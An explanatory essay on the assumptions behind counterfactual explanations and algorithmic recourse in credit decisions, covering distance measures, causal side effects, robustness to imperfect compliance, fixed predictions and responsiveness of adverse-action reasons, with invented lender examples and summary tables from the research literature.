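# What Counterfactual Explanations Assume: Actionable Features, Stable Models and Independent Changes

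## What a counterfactual explanation is and what it takes for granted

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's features that would have changed a machine-learning model's decision about that person. Features are the inputs to the model, such as income or years in the current job. In a typical example, a bank tells a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year that it would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. The usual examples come from lending, but others come from hiring, bail and medical treatment.

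The model behind such a decision is a function that a lender fits to records of past borrowers. It takes a new applicant's feature values and returns either "accept" or "reject". With only two features, say income and savings, every possible applicant is a point on a graph, and a line or curve called the decision boundary separates the accepted points from the rejected ones. Most models have too many features to draw, but a rejected applicant is still some distance from the boundary, and a counterfactual explanation describes a point just across it.

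The loan example, and the form that most later work builds on, come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, trace the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who held in 1973 that "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the closest possible world in which A holds. They also point to a 2014 method that explained why a classifier had labelled a website as adult content by finding the words whose removal would have changed the label. Wachter and colleagues applied the idea to decisions about people. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that if those variables had had other values, "and all other variables had remained constant",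 it would have returned a different score. A firm can give such an explanation without disclosing its model, and the applicant need not understand how the model works.

### Finding the nearest different decision

Many changes would carry a rejected applicant across the boundary, and an explanation should report a small one. That makes the search an optimisation problem. In the notation of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, it reads:

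minimise dist(x, x_F) over x, subject to h(x) ≠ h(x_F)

Here x_F is the list of the applicant's actual feature values (F for "factual"), h is the model, and h(x_F) is the decision she received. Any other list of feature values she might have had is written x. The condition h(x) ≠ h(x_F) keeps only the lists that would change the decision, and dist measures how far each one is from her own. The closest x is the counterfactual, and the applicant reads how it differs from x_F. Researchers often also require x to be plausible, which rules out combinations of values that no real person has.

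Wachter and colleagues solved a softened version of the problem with the same software that trains neural networks. Their search keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the person's features, x, from their actual values, x_F, whereas training adjusts the weights to fit fixed data. It minimises λ(f(x) − y)² + dist(x, x_F), where f(x) is the model's numerical score, y is the desired score, and λ is a penalty that the search raises until f(x) is close enough to y. The search starts from several random points, which can lead to different results, so one applicant may have several true counterfactuals.

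A lot depends on dist. Income runs into the tens of thousands and years in a job rarely go past forty, so a plain sum of differences would treat a raise of £100 as a bigger change than a whole career. Wachter and colleagues put the features on a common scale by dividing each difference by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people in the data typically differ on it:

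dist(x, x_F) = Σ |x_k − x_F,k| / MAD_k

The sum runs over all features k. The MAD for income is the median of the distances between each person's income and the median income. If five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000, the median is £30,000, the distances are £10,000, £5,000, zero, £10,000 and £60,000, and the MAD is £10,000. If the MAD for time in the current job is two years, then a raise of £10,000 and two more years in the job count as equally large changes. The richest applicant could earn ten times as much without changing the MAD, which is why it was chosen over the more common standard deviation. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

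In their own test, they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features: undergraduate grade average, score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT) and race. They then calculated what would have to differ for each student to get an average prediction. Without a common scale, the search tended to change the undergraduate average, because its numbers span a much narrower range than the exam scores. One student with an average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3 would have needed an average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. Another student's counterfactual had a negative average. When they scaled each feature by its MAD, the first student's average stayed at 2.7 and the LSAT score rose to 34.9.

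This removes the absurdities, but the resulting distance still has little to do with effort. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine two lenders with different training data. At one, $5,000 of income counts as much as a year in the job, and at the other, $10,000 does, so the same applicant might get a different explanation from each. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for her to earn the money. Barocas and colleagues would rather measure how much money, time or effort a change takes, though they add that this varies from person to person and that a lender can't easily know it.

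### Three uses for one sentence

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations to help a person understand why a decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a better result in future, "based on the current decision-making model". For example, someone who learns that a lender rejected her because of a low income can check whether the lender had her income right.

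The aims can pull apart. For two Black students in the law school data, the nearest counterfactual combined a higher LSAT score with being white. As advice this is useless. As grounds for a complaint it is valuable, since it shows that the prediction depended on race. (The reverse inference fails, as the authors note: a counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that race played no part, because it reports only some of the features that mattered.)

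Understanding and contesting a decision concern something the lender has already done, so the explanation only has to be true of the model. That may not be enough for learning what to change, which concerns a future decision. The authors recognised some of this difficulty. They conceded that changing one attribute may change others, but defended leaving causes out of the method. They also suggested that a firm might promise to honour its explanation for a set period.

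### From explanation to advice

Barocas and colleagues give the example that a lender would have approved an applicant's request had she earned $5,000 more. As a statement about the model, this means that if 5,000 is added to the income field in her file and nothing else is changed, the model will return "accept". That is either true or false, and the lender can check it in a moment. As advice, it means that she should earn $5,000 more, apply again and expect to get the loan. This involves a prediction about her, the labour market and the lender some months from now, which running the model on an edited file does not test.

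Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera describe the shift from one reading to the other in steps. What would have had to be different in the past becomes what should be different in the future, and then what the person should do. They write that counterfactual explanations inform people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". Shmueli and colleagues draw a related distinction between explainable AI and causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Causal inference needs assumptions about the process that generated the data, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts from a given model and reports the correlations it has learned, which may or may not match causes in the world. Wachter and colleagues had made this point in 2017, writing that such statements describe someone's beliefs, which need not reflect reality. Their example is a person who considers others trustworthy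 because they are Capricorns.

Some evidence suggests that people move from what would change a model's prediction to what would change the real outcome without noticing. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They all judged nine factors, ranging from an advanced degree to an office plant. A control group heard nothing about AI. A prediction group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. An explanation group also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

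The explanation group recommended the corresponding actions more strongly than the other groups did, but it didn't rate the factors as better predictors of salary than the prediction group did. The explanations therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs about what would raise pay, and not just about what correlates with it. A second experiment, with 271 people, found the same gap. In that experiment, a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that their explanations also describe correlations, lowered the recommendations to the prediction group's level. The effect in the first experiment was small (about 3% of the variation), though it appeared even for the office plant. Participants were also advising an imaginary friend, so they had nothing at stake. Someone seeking a real loan might think harder, or might rely on the explanation even more.

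Recourse is the ability to reverse an unfavourable decision by acting, and the term also refers to the recommended action itself. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between explaining why a bank rejected a loan applicant and telling her what she can do to get the loan in future. Explaining the rejection requires only the relation between the model's inputs and its output, while recommending an action also requires knowledge of how the inputs affect one another. The survey therefore sorts features by whether and how a person can change them. A bank balance is actionable, meaning that the person can change it directly. A credit score is mutable but not actionable, because it changes only as a result of something else, such as regular debt payments. A birthplace is neither mutable nor actionable. The vast majority of the more than 50 papers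 in the survey offered methods for explaining why a decision was made.

Researchers still conflate the two questions. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods, the largest such collection so far. Its abstract describes counterfactual explanations as informing individuals of "the actions required" to overturn a decision, but its measure of validity is closer to the "why" question. Validity is the share of people for whom a method finds feature values that the model would accept, and nobody in the test acts on those values. In data on criminal defendants, for example, the benchmark holds age group, race and sex fixed but lets criminal history change, so a method can in principle earn a perfect score by assigning defendants a less serious criminal history. Even by this measure, methods sometimes fail. In one set of credit data, the 2017 method found a counterfactual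 for every sampled applicant when the model was linear, but for only 70% of them when it was a small neural network.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) uses "validity" in a more demanding sense, which is the one that matters to anyone deciding whether to follow the advice. In this sense, a recommendation is valid if applicants who carry it out receive the favourable decision when the model evaluates them again.

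### What the advice assumes

For the loan sentence to be valid in this sense, three things have to hold:

- A change in the feature corresponds to something the applicant can do.
- The model and the world around it will be the same when she returns.
- One feature can change while the rest stay put (the independence assumption).

All three assumptions come from Barocas and colleagues, who arrange them differently, under four headings. The first is that a change in a feature maps onto an action, which includes the belief that "everything else can be held constant". The second is the matter of scale discussed above. The third concerns the rest of a person's life. For example, someone who wants a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in her current one because a lender tells her that longer employment would help her get a loan. The fourth is that the model is stable over time,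 monotonic (going further in the recommended direction never hurts) and binary in its outcomes. Loan decisions aren't binary, since they involve an interest rate as well as a yes or no.

To work out what else changes when a person acts, researchers use a structural causal model. The model has one equation for each variable, stating how its causes and some unobserved factors produce it. *Algorithmic Recourse*, by Karimi and colleagues, gives an example with two variables, salary and savings, in which people save 30% of their salary. The equation for savings is savings = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects savings, such as an inheritance. The model represents an action as an intervention, which sets or shifts one variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. If an applicant's salary goes up by $10,000, her savings go up by $3,000. If an aunt gives her $3,000,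 her savings go up but her salary stays the same, because savings do not appear in the equation for salary. A counterfactual explanation that mentions only salary describes an applicant with the new salary and the old savings, which she could match exactly only by getting the raise and saving none of it.

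## A loan applicant told to earn more: one feature, several possible actions

A lender who tells an applicant to earn more has told her which feature to change, but not how to change it. The applicant could look for a better-paid job, ask for a raise or work more hours. Barocas and colleagues consider a lender that looks at only two features, income and length of employment. A new job raises the applicant's income but resets her length of employment to zero, while waiting for a raise increases both. So two people can follow the same advice and one can be approved while the other is rejected.

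A constructed example, with an invented lender, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the lender takes an applicant's income in thousands of dollars, adds twice the number of years she has spent in her current job, and approves the loan if the total is at least 60. An applicant who earns $48,000 and has been in her job for three years scores 48 + 6 = 54. The lender rejects her and explains that it would have approved the loan had she earned $6,000 more. This is true, since 54 + 6 = 60. Here are four things she might do next:

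| Action | Income | Years in job | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works more hours in the same job and earns $6,000 more right away | $54,000 | 3 | 60 | Approval |
| Takes a new job that pays $56,000 | $56,000 | 0 | 56 | Rejection |
| Stays 18 months and gets a $3,000 raise | $51,000 | 4.5 | 60 | Approval |
| Stays three years with no raise | $48,000 | 6 | 60 | Approval |

In the second row she beats the lender's target by $2,000 and is still rejected. A new job would have to pay $60,000 for her to qualify, a raise of $12,000, which is twice what the lender recommended. In the third row she gets the loan with half the recommended raise, and in the fourth with no raise. The $6,000 figure is right only if her income rises before she has spent any more time in her current job.

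Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who could qualify with either $5,000 more in income or six more months in her job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she may as well wait. If she needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job immediately, income may be the more useful feature to mention, provided the new salary makes up for the lost tenure. The lender can't tell which situation she is in from the income and job tenure in her file.

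Some features are less ambiguous. Someone who needs fewer lines of credit can cancel a card or pay off a loan. But as Barocas and colleagues point out, this advice seems clear because the reader already knows which actions change the feature, and the explanation doesn't provide that knowledge.

### Naming the action

The lender could name an action as well as a feature. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, tested whether people would prefer this. They asked 54 crowd workers to play a loan officer and rank three explanations for each of 15 customers. One explanation gave only the counterfactual, such as the income the customer would have needed. Another added a specific action, and the third added a general type of action, such as finding ways to reduce total debt. The workers put the explanation with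 a specific action first in 49% of the 810 rankings, the one with a general action in 26% and the counterfactual alone in 25%.

Low income was an exception. One customer, Evan, earned $30,000 and would have needed more than $42,000. The suggestions were to change jobs, find a second job or get a promotion, which many participants found condescending or impolite. "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done," one wrote. The participants were speaking for the lender, so the study didn't test how rejected applicants would take such advice.

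The problem in the table above also applies to Evan's case. The model's inputs included his five years of employment. The researchers found the $42,000 threshold by varying only his income, so he can't use it to work out what he would need to earn if he changed jobs, which was one of the suggestions.

Singh and colleagues propose a more systematic approach that treats the advice as a planning problem. The applicant's current features are the starting point and the counterfactual is the goal. Each action has a cost, which may differ between people, and a probability of leading to each possible result. A planning algorithm then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. This approach suits the problem, but it needs much more information than a counterfactual explanation does. A lender would have to estimate how likely this particular applicant is to get a promotion if she asks for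 one, and records of past loans contain little information about that.

### Features that have to stay the same

Barocas and colleagues describe a loan applicant who learns that she should increase her income and lower her debt, and who changes careers in the process. Nobody told her to avoid this, and she may not know that the lender looked at her employment history. She might have stayed in her old job if she had known that her length of employment counted.

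This is a side effect of keeping explanations short. A counterfactual explanation lists what should change and leaves out what should stay the same, which is nearly everything in a model with hundreds of features. A full list would be accurate but too long to use. The lender could instead warn the applicant only about features she is likely to disturb while following the advice. "Earn $6,000 more, but don't leave your job" would have been enough here. To write that warning, however, the lender has to guess which actions she is considering, so it still has to map features to actions.

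### Going part of the way, or too far

The invented lender's rule is monotonic: more income and more years in the job never lower the score. If the applicant gets a raise of $4,000 instead of $6,000, she is still short, but closer. Machine-learning models don't have this property unless their developers impose it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that scores people with two to four years in their job higher than people with five or more. An applicant who waited until her sixth year would do worse under such a model. They also describe a model in which more debt lowers an applicant's score until her income reaches a certain level, and raises it after that. Whether she should pay off a loan would then depend on how much she earns by that time.

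Applicants often follow an explanation only partway, even when the model itself causes no problems. Zhou (2023), in *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations*, considers an applicant who is told to earn $1,000 more a month, gets $800 and reapplies in the hope that it is enough. Another can pay down only two of the four credit card accounts on her list, and a third misreads the list as a choice of any one item. If the lender rejects them again, it issues a new explanation, which may recommend different changes. In the worst case, an applicant goes in circles, partly following each explanation and never getting the loan.

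Zhou proves that this can't happen if the method always finds the approved point closest to the applicant. For numerical features, let x be her starting point, x* the closest approved point, and w the point on the way to x* where she stops. Zhou measures distance, d, by converting each feature to percentiles and adding up the changes. Moving from x to w brings her exactly d(x, w) closer to x*, and at most that much closer to any other approved point. So x* is still the closest, and she gets the same advice again. Her total effort is then no greater than if she had made all the changes at once.

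Many methods don't find the closest point, though. They follow the slope of the model's score or search at random, and return the first approved point they reach. Zhou tested three such algorithms in four configurations each, on two financial datasets, and found that partial progress affected them very differently. Partial progress can even help the applicant, because if an explanation lands well inside the approved region, $800 may be enough and stopping there saves some effort.

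### Near misses

Another line of work assumes that people try to follow the advice in full but don't hit the target exactly. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, distinguish between the recourse that a lender prescribes and the recourse that a person implements. Someone who needs a $500 raise may get $505, or $499.95. They represent the difference as random noise, drawn from a normal distribution and added to every feature. The invalidation rate is the probability that the noise carries the person back across the decision boundary. For a logistic regression model and an explanation found by the method of Wachter and colleagues, it equals

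1 − Φ(s / (σ‖∇f‖))

s is how far the target's score lies above the threshold, σ is the typical size of the error in each feature, and ‖∇f‖ is how steeply the score changes as the features change. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(0) is one half. An explanation whose target lies exactly on the threshold has s = 0 and fails half the time, because an error is as likely to move the applicant's score below the threshold as above it.

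The invented applicant is in this position because $6,000 takes her to exactly 60. Suppose she gets her raise right away, but it typically misses her target by about $1,000 in either direction. Her chance of rejection is 50% if she aims for $6,000, 16% if she aims for $7,000, and about 2% if she aims for $8,000. Lowering the risk requires a larger raise, and Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for linear models.

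Pawelczyk and colleagues then measured the failure rate on three datasets, covering census records, consumer credit and criminal defendants. The noise had a standard deviation of a tenth of each feature's range, far larger than five cents on a $500 raise. Explanations from the 2017 method failed 43% to 50% of the time. Their own method, PROBE, lets the user choose an acceptable failure rate and searches for a target that meets it with a small change. With the limit set at 35%, PROBE failed 24% to 35% of the time. It recommended larger changes than the 2017 method in every case, by a factor of about 1.2 to almost 5.

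In this setup, a raise of $500 and a raise of $50,000 are equally uncertain. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, argue that errors should grow with the size and number of the changes. They split the advice into steps and add noise to each one in proportion to its size. Each step starts from where the previous one actually left the person. They also make the noise favour combinations of features that are common in the data. If people with high incomes tend to have high savings, an error that leaves someone with a high income and no savings is less likely. To estimate a failure rate, they simulate the sequence 1,000 times and count how often it ends in a rejection.

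Their method, ROSE, uses reinforcement learning to find sequences that survive this noise. They compared it with seven others, using a small neural network as the decision model. The table gives the average failure rates for three of the methods when errors build up over several steps:

| Method | German credit data | US census income data | US criminal defendants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter and colleagues | 75% | 68% | 67% |
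| PROBE | 70% | 47% | 65% |
| ROSE (multi-step version) | 23% | 4% | 1% |

PROBE does poorly here partly because it gets its safety margin from larger changes, which now add more noise. Another method, CROCO, came close to ROSE on the German data, with a failure rate of 25%. But it found valid advice for only about half of the applicants, and its advice changed 20 features at a time, while ROSE's changed about two. The 2017 method also changed 20, even though its distance measure is supposed to keep explanations short. However, ROSE found valid advice for only 71% of applicants on the German data, while the 2017 method found some for everyone. The comparison also favours ROSE because Xuan and colleagues tested all the methods on the kind of noise they designed ROSE to withstand.

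These failure rates all come from simulations and depend heavily on how much noise the researchers chose to add. I trust the numbers less than the direction of the results, which is that advice that stops right at the boundary is fragile and longer plans have more chances to go wrong. The simulations also leave out the failure in the first table. The applicant who changed jobs exceeded her income target but lost three years of tenure. That loss was a predictable result of the action she chose, not random noise, so a safety margin of $1,000 or $2,000 wouldn't have helped her.

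### Which change counts as small

So far the lender has always recommended a higher income. It could instead have told the applicant to stay in her job for three more years, since that would also bring her to 60. How the lender converts years into dollars determines which change is the nearest counterfactual.

Barocas and colleagues describe two lenders, one that equates a year of work with $5,000 and one that equates it with $10,000. The lenders can give the same applicant different advice even if they use the same decision rule. Suppose another applicant could qualify either by earning $14,000 more or by staying in her job two more years. The first lender counts two years as $10,000, which is less than $14,000, so it tells her to stay. The second counts them as $20,000, so it tells her to earn more.

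Some evidence suggests that such distances only loosely track what people are willing to do. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people rated how willing they would be to carry out various plans, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the distance. Researchers still use distance because they have nothing better. For example, *RecourseBench* uses the straight-line distance between a person's old and new feature values to represent how much effort the advice would take overall.

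### A loan at what interest rate?

Real lenders also set an interest rate, so a counterfactual explanation has to target a particular rate. Suppose the invented lender charges 18% to applicants who score at least 60 and 9% to those who score at least 75. "Earn $6,000 more" is then advice for getting the 18% loan. An applicant who can afford only the 9% loan would need to earn $21,000 more, which the explanation omits.

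With a single score, she could at least work out that more income would help. But Barocas and colleagues point out that a low-interest loan may require different changes from a high-interest one. For example, a higher income might be enough for a high-interest loan, while a low-interest one also requires less debt. She may not realise that the explanation concerns one specific rate, and may conclude that she can't get a better one. The lender chooses which rate the explanation targets, and nothing stops it from choosing the one that earns it the most.

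### Letting the applicant choose

A common response to these problems is to give people a diverse set of counterfactual explanations, because users' needs vary and the developer generally doesn't know them. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods for doing this. One widely used method, DiCE, comes from *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019).

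The invented lender could offer three options: earn $6,000 more now, stay in her job three more years, or stay 18 months and earn $3,000 more. This helps a good deal because the applicant knows whether a raise is likely and how soon she needs the money, so she can choose without telling the lender anything about her life. She also learns from the list that length of employment matters, which might keep her from taking the new job. But each option is still a set of feature values, not an action, and the lender still decides which options to include.

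The drawback for the lender is that listing several options reveals the model. From the first two options, the applicant can see that $6,000 more income has the same effect as three more years of tenure, so each year counts as much as $2,000. If she knows that the rule is a weighted sum, she can use her own income and tenure to work out the whole rule, which is income in thousands of dollars plus twice the years of tenure, with a threshold of 60. A realistic model has more features and a more complicated boundary, so recovering it would take many more explanations, but a lender issues explanations to many applicants. Barocas and colleagues expect firms that worry about trade secrets or gaming to resist. The same concern applies to interactive tools that let people try out changes, although some exist, such as Credit Karma's credit score simulator.

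The lender could also ask applicants what they can do. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) presents a method that asks the user a few questions. It finds valid advice more often than methods that don't ask, and the advice takes less effort to follow. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), human judges took on the profiles and preferences of 100 made-up users. They rated 60% of recommendations as reasonable when the method allowed for differing preferences, compared with 33% for a standard method. Neither test involved people who had been refused something. Asking also means collecting more personal information, which raises a privacy problem discussed in a later section.

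Choosing and asking both work best for people who have several options. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) simulated loan applicants who could change one to four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. Their most thorough search found changes that would win approval and leave a realistic profile for 96% of applicants who could change all four features, 80% of those who could change three, 54% of those who could change two and 22% of those who could change only one. Budde and colleagues chose the changeable features at random, so these figures don't describe any real population. But an applicant who can't change her income or savings gains little from a longer list of ways to change them.

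## Credit applicants whom no available action would help

Some rejected applicants can do nothing to get approved. If a model counts any past default heavily enough, no raise or amount of saving can make up for one, and the model will reject an applicant who has defaulted for as long as the lender uses it. The lender can still give her a true counterfactual explanation, "had you never defaulted, you would have got the loan", but she can't act on it.

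Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, developed a way to detect such cases. An ordinary search for counterfactuals isn't enough, because a search that finds nothing may simply have missed something. Their method starts from a list of the changes that are possible for a given person. Some features, such as age, can't change by any action. Others can change in only one direction (people gain PhDs but don't lose them) or only in whole steps (from five credit cards to three, but not to half a card). An action, a, is a list of the amounts by which a person changes each of her features, and A(x_F) is the set of all the actions open to someone with features x_F. The problem is then:

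minimise cost(a) over a in A(x_F), subject to h(x_F + a) = accept

Ustun and colleagues show how to check whether any action would help an applicant when the model is linear, meaning it approves her if a weighted sum of her features is high enough. They list a finite set of options for each feature, including "no change", and give each option a variable that is either 0 or 1. The solver must pick exactly one option per feature. This makes the problem an integer program, which standard software can solve exactly. In their tests, the software took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action that would get the applicant approved or prove that none would.

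When the features can change independently, it is simple to prove that no available action would help an applicant. If the weighted sum falls short even with every actionable feature at the best value the person can reach, it falls short for every other combination too. It follows that a linear model that uses only actionable features gives everyone a way to be approved, unless it rejects everybody. Adding a single fixed feature can be enough to leave some people with no way to be approved.

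Whether any action would help an applicant depends on how far each feature is allowed to change. If income has no upper limit, nearly anyone can qualify by earning enough, and a raise from $50,000 to $1 million would count as an option. Ustun and colleagues therefore also measure the difficulty of the easiest action that would work. They express each change as a shift in percentiles and take the largest one, so a difficulty of 0.25 means that the applicant must shift some feature by at least 25 percentiles.

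The researchers first tested nine models on data about 30,000 credit card holders. The models differed only in the strength of a penalty that makes a model use fewer features, a setting that developers routinely adjust. A stronger penalty hardly affected accuracy, but it left fewer people with a way to change the decision, because the models dropped features that people could act on. Among people who could still change the decision, the median difficulty score for doing so rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The researchers reran the test with different features held fixed and traced the problem to one feature, which recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults.

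A second test concerned young adults, who are often missing from lenders' records because few of them have had loans. The researchers trained one model on a representative sample and another on the same sample without anyone under 35, and set both to approve 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

The results of this test also depend heavily on the list of possible changes. For one 28-year-old, the changes that would help under the first model included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. The model had learned to count such payments in an applicant's favour, and the researchers' list allowed the number to go up.

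### Checking every point a person can reach

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, use a method that works for any type of model. They list every combination of feature values an applicant could reach, which they call her reachable set, and run the model on each one. She has recourse if the model approves any of them, and otherwise no action available to her can change the rejection.

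Suppose an invented lender starts every applicant at 10 points. It adds 2 for a savings account, subtracts 1 for each credit card and subtracts 5 if the applicant has ever defaulted. It approves anyone with at least 8 points. One applicant has no savings account, two cards and a past default, which gives her 10 − 2 − 5 = 3 points. She can open a savings account and cancel her cards, but she can't undo the default. More cards would only lower her score, so her reachable set comes down to six points:

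| Past default | Savings account | Credit cards | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | 2 (now) | 3 | Rejection |
| Yes | No | 1 | 4 | Rejection |
| Yes | No | 0 | 5 | Rejection |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 5 | Rejection |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 6 | Rejection |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 7 | Rejection |

The highest score she can reach is 7. The nearest counterfactual is the same applicant without the default, who would score exactly 8. If the lender counted only defaults from the past three years, she could reach 8 by waiting.

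Real reachable sets are much larger. Twenty independent yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations. To keep the list manageable, Kothari and colleagues split the features into groups that don't affect one another and list the possibilities for each group separately. Within a group, they can link features. For example, an applicant whose account history grows by two years also gets two years older, which matters if the model uses age. The reachable set depends on the person, not the model, so a lender can compute it once and use it to compare many models.

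Sometimes a lender doesn't need to check whether an applicant has a way to win approval. Suppose the data include 1,000 people who repaid their loans, and the applicant could reach the feature values of 50 of them. A model that wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of the 1,000 rejects at most 49 of them, so it must approve at least one of the 50. The applicant can win approval by reaching that person's feature values.

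Kothari and colleagues ran their test on three public credit datasets with three types of model. XGBoost and random forests both combine many decision trees. The table gives the share of rejected people whom no possible action would help:

| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US home equity credit (5,842 people) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
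| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The share of applicants whom no available action would help depends heavily on the type of model, and no type is best in every case. On the home equity data, a lender could reduce this share from 31% to 22% by choosing the XGBoost model instead of the random forest, which was about as accurate.

A more accurate model may still reject some applicants whatever they do. Kothari and colleagues construct a small dataset in which the most accurate model rejects all 42 people who are 60 or older and have applied before. These applicants can't change either fact, yet 15 of them would have repaid. A lender that uses this model won't discover its mistake, because it never sees whether the people it rejects would have repaid.

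### Advice that nobody could follow

Methods that can't detect fixed predictions tend to recommend a change anyway. Kothari and colleagues tested DiCE, a widely used method for generating diverse counterfactuals, on the XGBoost model for the home equity data. For 42% of the rejected applicants, DiCE recommended a change that broke at least one of the constraints. For another 43%, it found no change to recommend, although about half of them had an option that met the constraints.

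The method of Ustun and colleagues also failed when features were linked, because it checks the limits on each feature separately. For example, it could recommend carrying balances on two credit accounts to someone who would have only one. On the logistic regression model for the same data, 41% of rejected applicants got an impossible recommendation. When Kothari and colleagues gave the method only the simplest constraints, such as which features are fixed, it seemed to find a solution for 99.9% of applicants, but for 95.5% the solution was impossible. In fact, 78% had a real option. A high success rate in a test of a recourse method may therefore only mean that the researchers specified few constraints.

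Listing every point works only if features take a limited number of values. For features such as exact income, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) draw random points from the reachable set in *Responsiveness Verification*. If they draw 459 points and the model rejects them all, their formula gives 99% confidence that the model would approve fewer than 1% of the points the person can reach. This doesn't prove that no reachable point would be approved, but a person with so few working options is unlikely to come across one by chance.

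Both approaches examine particular people, usually those in the lender's data, and can miss groups that the data leave out. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead search for whole ranges of feature values within which nobody has recourse. Their method covers only linear models, but it needs no data about individuals, so an outside auditor could use it before a lender deploys the model. They suggest that such an audit might prevent cases like that of a model for allocating livers in the United Kingdom, which shut out young patients no matter how ill they were.

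### Reasons that don't point to a remedy

United States law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Many lenders choose these reasons with SHAP or LIME, two methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. But a feature can contribute a lot to a rejection even if changing it would not lead to approval. In the example above, the applicant's two cards lowered her score by 2 points, so a notice could reasonably list "number of credit cards" as a reason. If she takes this as advice and cancels both, she will still be 3 points short of approval.

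Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measure how often this happens. The responsiveness score of a feature is the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would bring approval:

score of feature j = approved points reachable by changing j / all points reachable by changing j

They illustrate it with a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. Their invented model would approve her if she had two loans or none, but not if she had one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would be enough by itself, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't change it. In the credit card example, all three features score 0.

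The scores treat all possible changes alike, so a raise that doubles a person's income counts as much as a small one. A score of 2/3 therefore doesn't mean that she has a two-thirds chance of success. A score of 0 is more informative, since it means that no possible change to that feature will work on its own.

For their main study, Cheon and colleagues used the same three datasets as Kothari and colleagues. They generated a notice for each rejected person with up to four features, the number that a US regulator recommends. These are the results for logistic regression, as shares of all rejected people:

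| Data | Could win approval by changing one feature | Only by changing two or more | No way to win approval | SHAP notice lists at least one responsive feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US home equity credit | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 53.2% |

On the home equity data, 77% of the SHAP notices and 93% of the LIME notices listed no responsive feature. These figures make the methods look worse than they are, because 59% of the rejected people had no responsive feature to list. It is fairer to judge the methods on the other 41%, for whom changing one feature would have been enough. SHAP listed at least one such feature for a little over half of them. That share was about three quarters on the Give Me Some Credit data and zero on the German data.

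Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, cut the share of SHAP notices with no responsive feature from 100% to 65% on the German data, but only from 77% to 70% on the home equity data. People could change many of the unhelpful features, like the credit cards in the example, but not by enough to alter the decision.

The results also depend on how the developer fits the model. The XGBoost model in this study left 53% of rejected people in the home equity data without any option, compared with 22% for the one Kothari and colleagues fitted to the same data.

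Even a responsive feature can mislead people if the notice doesn't say how to change it. In another test, which used exact values for income and credit use, one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approval only by earning at least 581 less. Another applicant was using 99% of her available credit, and the model would have approved her at 66%, denied her at 55% and approved her again at anything below about 50%. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME notices in this test listed even one feature that had to change in the direction most people would expect and would lead to approval at any value past some threshold.

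Cheon and colleagues propose that notices list only responsive features. If there are none, the lender could withhold the explanation and alert the model's developers or a regulator, or warn the applicant that she would need to change several features together. The past default in the example has a responsiveness score of 0, but if it were a clerical error, an applicant who received no explanation would not know to dispute it. The lender could instead give the reasons for the decision separately from the advice, and say when it has no advice to give.

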